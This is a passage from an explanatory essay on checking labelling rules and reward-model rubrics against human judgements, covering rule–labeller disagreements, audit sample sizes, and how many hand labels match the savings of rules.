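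The filter also reproduces errors in the earlier judgements. If raters tend to prefer longer answers even when they are worse, a rubric that rewards length will usually pass and one that penalises padding will usually fail. The filter therefore can't find a rule that corrects people's judgement, because it counts every such correction as an error. In *OpenRubrics*, two reward models, rather than people, chose the preferred responses for the science and medical questions, so a rubric for those questions passes by matching the models' choices.

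If nobody can judge the cases that matter, developers can test a rubric only on easier ones and assume that the result carries over. For example, a rubric for forecasts about the next ten years might reproduce experts' preferences among forecasts for last year. That would be some evidence for the rubric, but it wouldn't test the criteria about changes too slow to show up in a year.

Another approach keeps all the rubrics but lets the verifier ignore individual ones. In a test by Kawabata and Sugawara, this helped more as the share of bad rubrics rose. But when nine in ten rubrics were good, the weaker of two verifiers did slightly worse than an ordinary verifier, perhaps because it rejected useful rubrics.

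### When the rule and the person disagree

If an approved rule and a person give a case different labels, either could be wrong. Their usual error rates give a first estimate. Suppose that a rule is right 95% of the time, that a person is right 91% of the time, as with film reviews, and that they err independently. When they disagree, the chance that the person is wrong is

(0.95 × 0.09) / (0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.91) ≈ 65%

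On Amazon reviews, where people mislabelled only 2%, the same calculation gives 28%. Always trusting the person would therefore damage a good rule on film reviews, while most of a rule's errors on Amazon reviews would remain if the developer always trusted the rule.

A second person can help by judging the case without seeing either answer. At these rates, an audit of 60 cases would produce about eight disputes on film reviews and four on product reviews, so the extra verdicts cost little. What to do next depends on the answer:

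- **Relabel the case** if the second person agrees with the rule. The first person probably misread it.
- **Revise the rule** if both people disagree with it and other cases share the feature that misled it. The reviews that mention "bad guys" are an example.
- **Record an exception** if both people disagree with the rule but the case is unusual, such as a review that begins "I expected an unwatchable sequel" and goes on to praise the film.

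Exceptions need occasional review, because several together may reveal a pattern that justifies revising the rule. For principles about values, a second verdict may not settle the matter, and people may have to reconsider both the principle and their judgment of the case, as in reflective equilibrium.

When a rule conflicts with a labelled case, automated methods usually assume the label is correct. Li and colleagues change the rules, while preference filters discard the rubric. Neither approach would detect that the original label was careless.

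Developers should keep every case that people have judged and run each revised rule on all of them, which takes almost no compute for keyword rules. This shows whether the revised rule gets any cases wrong that the earlier version got right. The old cases no longer show how accurate the rule is, because the developers revised it to fit them. To claim an error rate below 5% again, they need a new sample of 60 cases.

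### How many judgements use up the saving

Labelled cases can also train a classifier directly, and with enough of them the rules no longer save any work. Estimates of how many cases are needed vary greatly.

| Study | Task | Hand labels needed to match the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Three of four text classification datasets | About 10 per class |
| Zhu and colleagues | Finding names in text, harder dataset | About 400 sentences |
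| Zhang and colleagues | Four of six standard datasets | Under 200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bank queries (77 types) and products (31 types) | Over 1,000 |
| *Snorkel DryBell* | Classifying content about products | About 12,000 |
| *Snorkel DryBell* | Classifying content by topic | About 80,000 |

The largest savings figures come from *Snorkel DryBell* (2018), a study of rules in industrial use. They are a poor guide to what a small team would save today, because the rules labelled millions of examples and the study predates the widespread use of pretrained language models, which need far fewer examples to learn a task.

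With a pretrained model and only two classes, auditing a rule can take more labels than training a classifier directly. Twenty labelled film reviews were enough to train a classifier that beat a leading rule-based method, while checking a single rule to within 5% takes 60. This comparison slightly favours the classifier, because developers who train on 20 reviews still need other labelled reviews to test the result. But the rule-based methods needed correct labels too, and they kept improving until they had about 30 per class. With fewer than five per class, they still outperformed the classifier, so rules can save work where a qualified person can judge only a handful of cases.

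A model can learn to write rubrics from a small number of preference judgements if a strong model writes the rubrics it learns from. *CDRRM* trained a rubric writer on 1,000 preference pairs, with example rubrics from a much larger model. A judge using the trained writer's rubrics had an average accuracy of 85.6%, and training on 12,000 pairs raised this only to 86.0%. However, the rubric writer sees both responses before it produces any criteria, so a person couldn't approve its rubrics in advance. Approving each one afterwards would take at least one human verdict per comparison.
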